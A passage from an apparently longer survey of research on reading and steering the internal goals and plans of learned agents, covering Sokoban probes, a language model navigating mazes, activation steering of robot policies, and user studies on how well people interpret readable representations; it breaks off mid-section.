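The researchers then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores improved over these ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did. The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, the arrows at first ran through a corridor that the box would have blocked. A few ticks later, they followed a longer route that left the corridor open.

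The researchers tested whether longer plans take longer to form by building levels with a second box and target at the end of a corridor. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor's entrance and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with the shortest corridors and three extra steps with the longest.

When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows showing the plan moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows moved to the shortcut in some levels but stayed on the longer route in others. Arrows also appeared when the researchers removed the agent from the board, though on some boards they later faded.

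Bush and colleagues describe this as a search in which the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and are more doubtful. They agree that it holds a plan and improves it over time, but they found no sign that it compares several complete plans and picks the most valuable. A probe for the value of a plan also failed, though they have low confidence in this negative conclusion. The disagreement matters for inspecting goals because the arrows show where the boxes are going, but not how much the agent values each outcome.

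### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The edit adds a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

The researchers tested edits in 200 levels where the agent could take either a short or a long path, and in another 200 where it could push a box along either a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level using the long route.

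| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights worked much better than random ones, so the agent's behaviour depends on these directions. But random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly from one set to another. This is probably because there were only two routes, so anything that steered the agent away from the short one could send it down the long one. When the researchers edited only the long route, success fell, and it fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The box results are therefore better evidence that an edit can steer the agent toward a new route as well as block an old one.

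The researchers also used edits to help the agent. In another 200 levels with corridors, the agent failed every time because it blocked the entrance. When the researchers added the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearest box aside, the agent solved levels that it could otherwise solve only with extra thinking time. This is close to the kind of correction that readable goals are supposed to allow, except that the researchers already knew the solution.

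The layer where a probe was most accurate sometimes differed from the layer where edits worked best. The box probe scored highest in layer 2, but box edits worked best in layer 3. In another agent, which had nine layers, box edits worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a wider gap on ordinary difficult levels. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

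h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / (p · p),

where p is the probe's list of weights. For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score is 3. To raise it to 13, the edit adds 10/25 of p, which gives h′ = (2.2, 1.6).

The table compares how well they could read four features with how often an edit produced the intended action.

| Feature | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 0.86 | 49.3% |
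| Direction the agent will move | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% |

Some of the requested box moves would have made the level unsolvable, and the agent tended not to make them. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but only to 20.7% for the agent's own movement.

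This is far below the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved for the agent's path. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, in levels where a second route was available, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares in levels that were already hard. The probe may also have missed part of the agent's internal representation. In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled channels by eye, as Mini's team had with the maze agent, and edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time. They add that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that their test included moments when it was.

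Edits may also need to be repeated constantly. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This is reassuring if the agent's goal is right, but it would be a problem for someone trying to steer an agent away from a goal it had wrongly learned.

### Concepts that the researchers did not choose

A probe can detect only the concepts it was trained to find. Bush and colleagues chose theirs by thinking about how a plan for Sokoban might work. Among the alternatives they tested were probes that predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from the activations for the whole board. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but beat the raw-board comparison only slightly. Researchers who had looked only for a list of future actions might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

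When several routes are visible, the arrows also don't show which one the agent will follow first. The probes are linear, so they could miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. The follow-up study could not find a meaning for 21 of the network's channels.

For goal misgeneralisation, the probe's most important omission is the reason for the plan. The arrows lead to the targets, but in the training levels the target squares were also the squares that earned reward. An agent that had learned to seek some other feature of those squares would have produced the same arrows, just as the CoinRun agent ran to the right whether or not it was pursuing the coin. Testing this would require a new level that separates that feature from the targets. The arrows could then show which one the agent was seeking before it pushed a box, provided that the probe still worked in the new level.

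### A language model walking through a maze

Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal and a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They wrote each grid as rows of symbols and asked the model for one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open spaces to dense mazes. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in words before each move.

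The researchers did not train the model on mazes, either by reward or by imitation. With the whole grid visible, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did worse when parts of the grid were hidden, and the researchers suspect that its earlier training on problems such as mathematics and coding did not carry over.

An irrelevant object could distract the model from the goal it was given. In some mazes, it had to collect a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

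The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason, to test what information they contained about the grid. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and trained it to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network used as the probe was right for about 70% of cells overall and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for 39.1%.

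Arghal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but this linear probe could not have produced an accurate map even if the encoding were linear. Its score for "goal" is a weighted sum of the activations plus a fixed amount for each step across or down the grid. Changing the activations shifts the score equally in every cell, so the activations can't make it peak where the goal is. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates would be a fairer test. When the researchers probed for the distance to the goal, which avoids this problem, linear probes did about as well as small neural networks.

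In the decoded maps, the probe found most goal cells but also marked several neighbouring cells as goals, and it often missed walls. The most probable cells for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

These probes show that the model still represented a rough version of the map at the end of the prompt. Comparing them with probes on an untrained network would show how much of that version depends on what the model had learned. A comparison with probes on raw observations would be less useful, because the prompt contains the exact map.

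Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so that it could not use its early guesses to fill in the later ones. The best probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in only 7.3% of cases, so a person who relied on that forecast would usually be wrong. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a probe could beat that just by learning which sequences are common, since routes often continue in a straight line. A larger probe did no better overall, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the mazes themselves.

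### Whether the model's mistakes fit its map

When the model makes a wrong move, it may be pursuing something else, or it may represent the goal in the wrong place. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. Averaged across grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

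This is a useful way to analyse mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. The true grid explained an average of 86.9% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. Most of the moves that did not fit the decoded map were optimal on the true grid, from 61.1% on the largest grids to 86.6% on the smallest, so the model must have had information that the decoded map lacked. Some of the matches may also be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, and a mistaken move can easily fit an inaccurate map. In the densest mazes, where there is usually only one good move, the share of mistakes that the decoded map could explain fell to 37.4%.

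The researchers suggest that the model is uncertain about positions and that a single map doesn't show this uncertainty. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But this scoring is more lenient, because a move is more likely to fit at least one of ten maps than one particular map.

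To test whether the model uses the information the probes found, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and replaced the model's activations on one grid with those from the other. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the places in the text where the probes had worked. Replacing them in every layer did change it, but only at the symbols that spell out the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid symbols is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so that result is weak evidence about where the model keeps its goal. They think the information is spread across many layers. Someone could read the goal's rough position from one layer of this model but could not redirect the model by changing it there.

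### Subgoals in models that learned by imitation

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the next action of expert agents. The experts visited coloured squares in a set order, either by moving through a small grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. A program calculated the best routes for the grid experts, while the ant experts had learned by reinforcement learning. The sequence models learned only by imitation, without being told which colours an expert was trying to reach.

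The researchers divided each task in the grid into subgoals of four kinds. They trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the activations in a six-layer model. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, because when an expert has just started towards a new colour, its movements don't yet show which colour it is heading for. The probes gave the right subgoal a higher probability as the expert's movements provided more evidence.

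The researchers then trained a controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e′ = e + Ue.

The researchers kept the sequence model fixed and gave the controllers a subgoal label for each recorded movement. They could then make the model complete longer tasks, with subgoals in new orders, by switching on the controllers in the right order. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. The later layers may already have begun to turn the subgoal into a particular movement. But the controllers don't use the probes' weights, so their success does not show that the probes and controllers found the same representation.

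In a further experiment, another network learned without subgoal labels to choose a code of eight numbers, keep it for a while, and then switch to a new one. Each code sets a controller, so it works as a latent goal. For the ant, the network switched codes almost exactly when the subgoal changed. The researchers found out what a code meant by running the ant with random codes and noting which colour it reached. The eight numbers don't indicate a colour, so a person has to identify these goals by watching the ant.

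Reusing a code to send the ant to a chosen colour in a new situation had a clear but modest effect, and most attempts still failed. When the researchers switched partway through a journey to the code for the chosen colour, the ant reached that colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the switch. When the ant had never visited the two colours in that order during training, success rose from 10% to 24%.

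The researchers used reinforcement learning only in the last stage, to train a policy that chose the codes while the sequence model and the controllers stayed fixed. This solved long tasks with a single reward at the end, which ordinary reinforcement learning on the same sequence model could not. The training changed which codes the agent chose but not what each code did, so any labels people had already given the codes should still apply, unless the policy settled on codes nobody had examined.

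## Steering large robot policies along directions found inside them

In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) worked out what learned directions do by trying them, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done with their ant's codes, but in four much larger robot policies. Two of these, π0 and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, build on video models. All four often reach for the wrong object, even when they have the skill to pick up the right one. The paper's method, Contrastive Direction Steering (CDS), redirects the gripper towards a position that a person or another program supplies.

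### Where the directions sit

π0.5 plans a short run of movements at once, called a chunk. It starts from random numbers and turns them into commands over ten small steps. A part of the network called the action expert does this, using features that a separate vision-language network extracts from the images and the instruction.

The action expert holds a list of 1,024 numbers for each movement in the chunk. A direction is a fixed set of offsets to these lists. At each of the ten steps, CDS adds a weighted sum of 64 directions,

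h ← h + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₆₄b₆₄,

where h stands for the action expert's lists, each b is a direction and each α is its strength. The offsets enter at the start of the action expert, so they do not change how the vision-language network interprets the instruction.

### Learning directions without a target

Most offsets do very little. Random ones moved the gripper by a median of only 2.8 mm. To find more useful ones, the training program takes scenes from recorded demonstrations and compares the policy's predictions with and without each offset, using the same scene and the same random numbers. It scales each change in the prediction to length 1 and, for each direction, reduces

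−log [ Σ e^(u·u′/T) / Σ e^(u·w/T) ].

Here u and u′ are changes that one direction causes in two different cases, and w is a change that another direction causes. With T = 0.1, a pair of identical changes adds about 22,000 to its sum and a perpendicular pair adds 1. Training therefore favours directions that each have the same effect in every scene and a different effect from the others, without anyone specifying what those effects should be. A further penalty discourages movements unlike those in the demonstrations.

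To measure what each direction does, the researchers then run the policy on 16 new observations, with the direction at strength 1 and without it, and average the change in where the gripper would end up. This gives a table with three numbers per direction, for movement along x, y and z. In the version of π0.5 trained for the simulated household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, 60 of the 64 directions moved the gripper far enough and consistently enough to use. Of all possible headings, 98% were within 25 degrees of the movement produced by one of these directions. The table's entries are distances, so they need no separate calibration, unlike the goal numbers of the arm trained on labelled object positions.

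### From a click or a key to a movement

A person can click on an object in the camera image, or a vision-language model can point to it. The program then finds where the line of sight through that pixel meets the table and places the target a fixed height above that point.

Alternatively, a person can press a key for forward, back, left, right, up or down. The program works out where the policy's own chunk would end and places the target one step further in the chosen direction, so pressing "left" puts the target to the left of that endpoint. If nobody presses a key, the policy acts without steering.

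The simpler way to choose a direction is to look it up in the table. Let d be the correction needed, from where the gripper would end up without steering to the target. The program picks the direction whose recorded effect m points most nearly the same way as d, and sets its strength to

α = (d · m) / (m · m),

up to a maximum. If d is (6, 0, 0) cm and the best entry is (3, 1, 0) cm, the strength is 18/10 = 1.8. The gripper should then move by (5.4, 1.8, 0) cm and end 1.9 cm from the target. The second way starts from the policy's prediction and adjusts all 64 strengths together, in two steps of gradient descent on the distance to the target.

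### Success with and without steering

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Hard-62 is a set of 62 LIBERO tasks that π0.5 usually fails. LIBERO-PRO changes the positions or appearance of objects, the wording of instructions, or the goals. RoboLab-120 is another set of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Benchmark | Policy | No steering | Table lookup | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
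| Hard-62 | π0.5 | 5.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| Hard-62 | π0 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Hard-62 | FastWAM | 1.3 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Hard-62 | Cosmos Policy | 2.7 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| LIBERO-PRO | π0 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 47.7 |
| LIBERO-PRO | FastWAM | 43.9 | 42.2 | 47.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Cosmos Policy | 51.3 | 44.4 | 53.2 |
| RoboLab-120 | π0.5 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 33.1 |

All these runs took their target positions from the simulator, so they do not measure how well people steer. When a vision-language model chose the targets from images instead, π0.5 completed 17.1% of Hard-62 tasks with the gradient method, down from 20.3% with simulator targets but above the 5.0% it completed without steering. That test still used the simulator's depth readings to turn image points into positions.

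Some of the improvement comes from having the target's location. A basic controller that moved the gripper straight towards the target, then handed control back to π0.5, completed 16.7% of Hard-62 tasks. But it did much worse than the unsteered policy on the other two benchmarks, probably because moving in a straight line doesn't account for obstacles or good ways of approaching an object. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a method that receives no target and pushes activations towards those seen in successful runs. Gökmen and colleagues' version of it completed only 6.5% of Hard-62 tasks.

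Steering can also lower a policy's success rate. On LIBERO-PRO, the gradient method reduced π0.5's success from 96.4% to 84.1% when only the wording had changed, even though the targets were correct. It raised success from 26.6% to 45.6% when objects had changed places and from 26.0% to 52.1% when the goal had changed.

On a real Franka arm, the score rose from 32% to 79% with partial successes counted as half, and from 28% to 67% with only full successes counted. Here the targets did come from clicks, keys or a vision-language model, but Gökmen and colleagues do not report separate scores for each. Each method had about 45 trials, which one of the researchers scored knowing which method was in use. The difference is probably too large for biased scoring to explain, but the experiment gives little evidence of how well an ordinary operator would do.

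### Directions labelled with words

CDS directions have measured effects but no names. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) started from words instead. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector to the network's running result, and that vector makes some words more likely as output. If the words it boosts most include "slow", "slowest" and "calm", the neuron can go into a group labelled "slow". They formed these groups by hand or with an automatic search for similar words. They steered the policy by holding the activations of a whole group at a constant value.

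These labels describe which words the neurons favour, and some may not do even that accurately. One neuron in the "low" group also favoured "high", and the "slow" group included neurons for "safe".

In simulation, "fast" groups moved the gripper 28% further on average than "slow" groups, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to large depending on the settings. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" groups produced movements much like the unsteered ones. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so the test can't show whether a slowed arm would finish its task. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group might make a robot careful or cause it to get stuck.

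Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering on OpenVLA, another robot policy, in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. At the highest strength, average task success fell from 71.4% to 27.4% when they steered for height and to 1.8% for speed. The gripper's average height fell slightly in all four sets of tasks, and its average speed rose in two and fell in two. They then let a controller adjust the strength during each task, which kept success between 71% and 76%. But average height and speed stayed close to their unsteered values, so much of the recovery may have come from steering less.

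Labels work better when they are based on what the robot does. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) recorded π0.5's activations, labelled the outcomes and trained linear probes to predict them. Like Taufeeque and colleagues, they then made the smallest edit that would bring a probe's prediction into the desired range. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted.

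| Desired behaviour | No steering | Written prompt | Word-labelled neurons | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Steering the word-labelled neurons also kept the arm's lift below 10 cm in about 74% of runs, but never kept it above 20 cm. Häon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which "low" worked but "high" did not.

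In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a stricter naming rule. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They give a feature a name such as "arm going down next" only if the name is true almost every time the feature is active, and keep the name only if this still holds in new episodes. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value made the arm move the named way in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%.

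### Does a direction stand for an object or a place?

A direction that reliably steers the robot can still be mislabeled. If a red block was always in the same place during training, a direction that sends the arm there could represent either the red block or the place. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that steering a single feature can't distinguish the two.

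They instead recorded all of a policy's activations at chosen layers during one task and replayed them while the policy faced a different scene. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after making the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, and if another block was there, it picked up that block.

They conclude that the activations specify coordinates rather than an object. But in simulation they replaced activations in the last layers of the action expert at every step, which is close to replaying the movements. The policy could still represent the object in earlier layers.

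*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that a policy can do so. The researchers edited an early layer at the word naming the object, so that a robot told to pick up an apple would go for a banana. They placed the objects at random in each trial, so the robot could not have succeeded by always going to the same position. It went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and completed the task with it in 93.3%. Each feature is a block of three numbers, and rotating the numbers within a block does not change the reconstruction, as with the puck's coordinates. A person can use such a block to redirect the robot without being able to interpret its individual numbers.

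### Directing a policy without reading its goal

For many jobs, an effect table may be all an operator needs. Someone who wants the robot to pick up a toy monkey can click on the toy without knowing why the policy was reaching for the corn. If the arm drifts, they can correct it at the next chunk. The table also avoids misleading names, because each entry is only a measured change in position. Some limits can be enforced without access to the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that clipping the arm's commanded movements worked well for keeping its lift within bounds.

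However, the table does not show what the policy is pursuing. Each entry is the gripper's end position with steering minus its end position without it, so the policy's destination cancels out. If one policy moves the gripper 10 cm right and another moves it 10 cm left, and steering along the same internal direction shifts both end positions 3 cm to the right, both tables will contain the same entry, although the policies may be pursuing different objects. Work on the maze agent's cheese vector at least started with a guess about what attracted the mouse.

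CDS calculates the path the gripper would take without steering, and an operator could look at it. On the real arm, this path covers about one second. It could show that the arm is moving towards a cup, but not whether the policy's goal is the cup or something behind it.

The losses on reworded instructions suggest that an operator should leave the policy alone when it is already right, so even someone who only wants to direct the robot needs some idea of what it will do. The operator also can't control everything, because CDS steers only the gripper's position and leaves grasping and releasing to the policy.

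Success under steering also doesn't show what the policy would do on its own. Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering only changes how likely the policy is to use movements it already has. But in a check on four situations, the probability densities that the steered and unsteered policies gave the same action chunk typically differed by a factor of about e^1675. Movements that are common under steering may therefore almost never occur without it.

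Grant and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA an empty instruction. In one LIBERO set, it still completed 96% of the tasks, compared with 99.2% when it had the instruction, so the scene alone was nearly always enough for the policy to select the intended task. In another set, success fell from 98.8% to 12% without the instruction.

Ahmed and colleagues come closer to interpreting the policy while it runs. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their system attributes the failure to a decision to close too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl. But like a probe, the system can report only concepts that the researchers chose in advance.

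## What user studies show about readable representations

In most experiments so far, the only people who read an agent's representation were the researchers who had built or studied it. Other teams have recruited participants and measured what they could do with representations meant to be readable. The participants worked with image generators, logical rules and game-playing agents. None of these studies asked people to read a trained agent's latent goal, but together they test many of the skills that doing so would require.

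### Moving sliders to match a picture

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues asked people to control a decoder with sliders, each of which set one latent number. Participants saw a fixed target picture next to the decoder's picture, which changed as they moved a slider. A percentage on the screen showed how well the two pictures matched.

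For pictures of simple shapes, this percentage is the area where the two shapes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If each shape covers 400 pixels and they overlap on 380, the match is 380/420, or just over 90%, which is enough to complete the question. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

The shapes varied in type, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A second set of pictures showed curves made by adding a wave to a straight line:

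x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

For each set, the researchers compared three models, each with five latent numbers. One used the true factors, and the others were a VAE and a plain autoencoder, which also compresses and restores images but lacks the VAE's penalty on the latent vectors.

Fifteen people recruited online worked with the shapes and another 15 with the curves. Each person tried all three models in random order, with five targets per model. The disentanglement score in the table is 1 when each latent number represents a single factor.

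| Pictures | Model | Disentanglement score | Targets matched | Difficulty rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |

The difference between the true factors and the plain autoencoder is far too large to be due to chance, but the VAE's position between them is less certain. The three representations rank in the same order on people's success as on disentanglement scores, which gives some support for judging a code by similar measures, such as the correlations for the labelled robot arm. But people still missed a quarter of the shape targets when every slider controlled exactly one factor.

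The researchers also watched three students do the tasks while thinking aloud. During the first question with the true factors, one student worked out what all five shape sliders did. With the VAE, the same student found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, much like the rotated coordinates in the puck example, and had to experiment to position it.

With the plain autoencoder, participants tended to give up looking for meanings and just nudge the sliders until the percentage rose. A successful match therefore doesn't prove that a participant understood the code, and some of the autoencoder's 15% and 34% probably came from nudging.

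### Handwritten digits

For handwritten digits, which have no known list of true factors, Ross and colleagues recruited 105 more people online. They gave each person seven targets and one of seven models, and required a 75% match.

With five continuous latent numbers, people matched 38% of targets using the plain autoencoder and 40% using the VAE, so the VAE's advantage almost disappeared. They matched 51% with InfoGAN, a model trained without labels to separate the digit from its style, and 62% with a VAE variant trained to make its latent numbers independent. They did best, at 73%, with a version of that variant that also used labels to give the digit's identity its own control. Labels therefore helped people use a code, although this model also had one more control than the others.

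Using ten continuous latent numbers instead of five hardly changed the averages, which were 35% for the plain autoencoder and 71% for the model with labels. These averages exclude anyone who matched no targets. Only 42% of recruits for the ten-number autoencoder stayed in the results, compared with 88% for the ten-number model with labels. If everyone excluded had matched nothing, the averages for all recruits would be about 15% and 62%, so the published figures probably understate the difference.

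Ten students, five for each code size, tried three of the digit models while thinking aloud, and the researchers asked them to name the sliders. The students often agreed on names for the sliders in the model with labels, and several described the same slider as a rotation or skew. Few could suggest any names for the plain autoencoder's sliders.

### Guessing one number at a time

The researchers compared the slider task with a simpler test in which people saw a picture and judged whether one of its latent numbers was low, medium or high. To help them, the researchers displayed either groups of example pictures for each level or rows of pictures in which only that number changed. Sixty people took this test, 15 for each combination of display and picture set.

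The test that used groups of examples failed to separate good codes from bad ones. People answered 75% of the shape questions correctly with the true factors and 61% with the plain autoencoder, but for the curves they scored 65% with the true factors and 81% with the autoencoder. Random guessing would give 33%. None of the differences between models in this test met the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

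Participants could answer by finding the most similar example, without working out what the number meant. This was often easy with the autoencoder's examples for the curves because they were so alike, but some true factors were hard to judge from still pictures. A rotation just above zero looks almost identical to one just below a full turn, but the correct answers are "low" and "high". The same problem could affect a robot's latent goal if one number represented the angle of a knob.

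### From a picture to an agent's goal

Sliders would be a natural way to set a latent goal. A person could adjust them until the decoded picture showed the puck in the right place, then give the resulting numbers to the policy. The labelled robot arm would need a small change for this, because its designers discarded the network that decodes latent numbers into images.

Participants in Ross and colleagues' study had two advantages that an agent's operator may lack. The picture responded immediately, while a robot arm takes time to move. The picture was also exactly what the task required, but an agent's policy may not produce the scene that its goal describes.

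Participants also knew what they were trying to produce, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar agent has a vector and wants to know what it represents. The students' names for the sliders are closer to this kind of interpretation than the matching scores are. Ross and colleagues expect that tens or hundreds of sliders would overwhelm people, which would rule out direct control of a goal like Director's, which has 1,024 numbers.

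### Judging whether readable rules are safe

People can also misjudge an agent even when every term in its instructions has a plain meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. Engineers use it to constrain robots, and some learning methods produce rules in it. The researchers found 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed such rules were interpretable, and none had tested the claim with people other than the authors.

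In one study, 62 adults, including some specialists in formal logic, were given an explanation of the notation and then judged 30 cases each. The cases came from a grid version of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without getting caught by red players, who never move. Each case included a map and a set of rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules.

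Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have been right about 50% of the time.

People also tended to err towards approval. Most of their answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Wrongly approving the rules is the more dangerous mistake, because a person checks a robot to find the cases in which it could fail.

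Neither translating the symbols into indented English nor drawing the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the poor results. People who knew more formal logic scored somewhat higher, but their scores still varied widely.

### Why clear terms do not give a clear forecast

Suppose an agent's rules are "reach the flag within 20 steps" and "stay more than one square from every red player for the first 20 steps". Both rules are easy to understand and sound sensible, but neither covers the journey home, so the agent could obey both and still lose by walking into a red player on step 21.

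To notice this, a person has to think about what the rules leave open as well as what they require. There are also many paths to consider, since an agent that can move in four directions has over a million possible ten-step paths on an open grid. Finding one path that wins is much easier than checking that none loses, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one that won.

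The task is easier when there is only one path to check. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave students and researchers formulas in a related logic and asked whether a given sequence of events satisfied them. Siu's team reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although people again had more trouble recognising violations than matches. The comparison is rough because these participants had training in the logic and only two answers to choose from.

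Greenman and colleagues also found that people made more errors translating English into formulas than on the other tasks. If latent goals are similar, people may make more mistakes writing a goal than reading one.

A latent goal such as "cup at this position" also leaves much unspecified, including the route. A trained policy will not try every possibility, so its behaviour may be easier to predict than the judgments in this experiment suggest. But to predict it, a person needs some knowledge of the policy, which the goal numbers alone do not provide.

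### Making people show their work

The same research group tried to help people judge rule sets by making them work through examples. For *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 adults and used a simpler game, in which the agent had to reach a target within 30 steps and avoid red players. Each person judged ten rule sets, this time only as valid or invalid.

Participants in two groups had to draw three permitted winning paths before answering "valid", or one permitted losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules. A control group answered without drawing paths.

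| Condition | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken without a clear gain in accuracy. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but this one offered two answers instead of three, so the increase doesn't show that people had improved.

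When nobody checked the paths participants drew, 34% of the paths broke the rules, so many participants had misunderstood what the rules allowed. Even correct paths could mislead people, because three winning paths don't prove that every permitted path wins. When a rule set was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected it.

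One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and look for a way it could. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having a program generate them. For a latent goal, a program could show the reader several situations in which the agent reaches the goal in an undesirable way.

### Following a tree without knowing what it means

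In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested whether people could work out an agent's next action from a decision tree. They trained agents on games, compressed each screen into 16 learned numbers, and fitted a tree to predict the agent's choices from those numbers. SCoBots also produce a tree, but in *ReShap* the original network still plays the game and the separate tree only approximates that network.

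Fifty participants received four game states and the tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent. For each state, they had to find the action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

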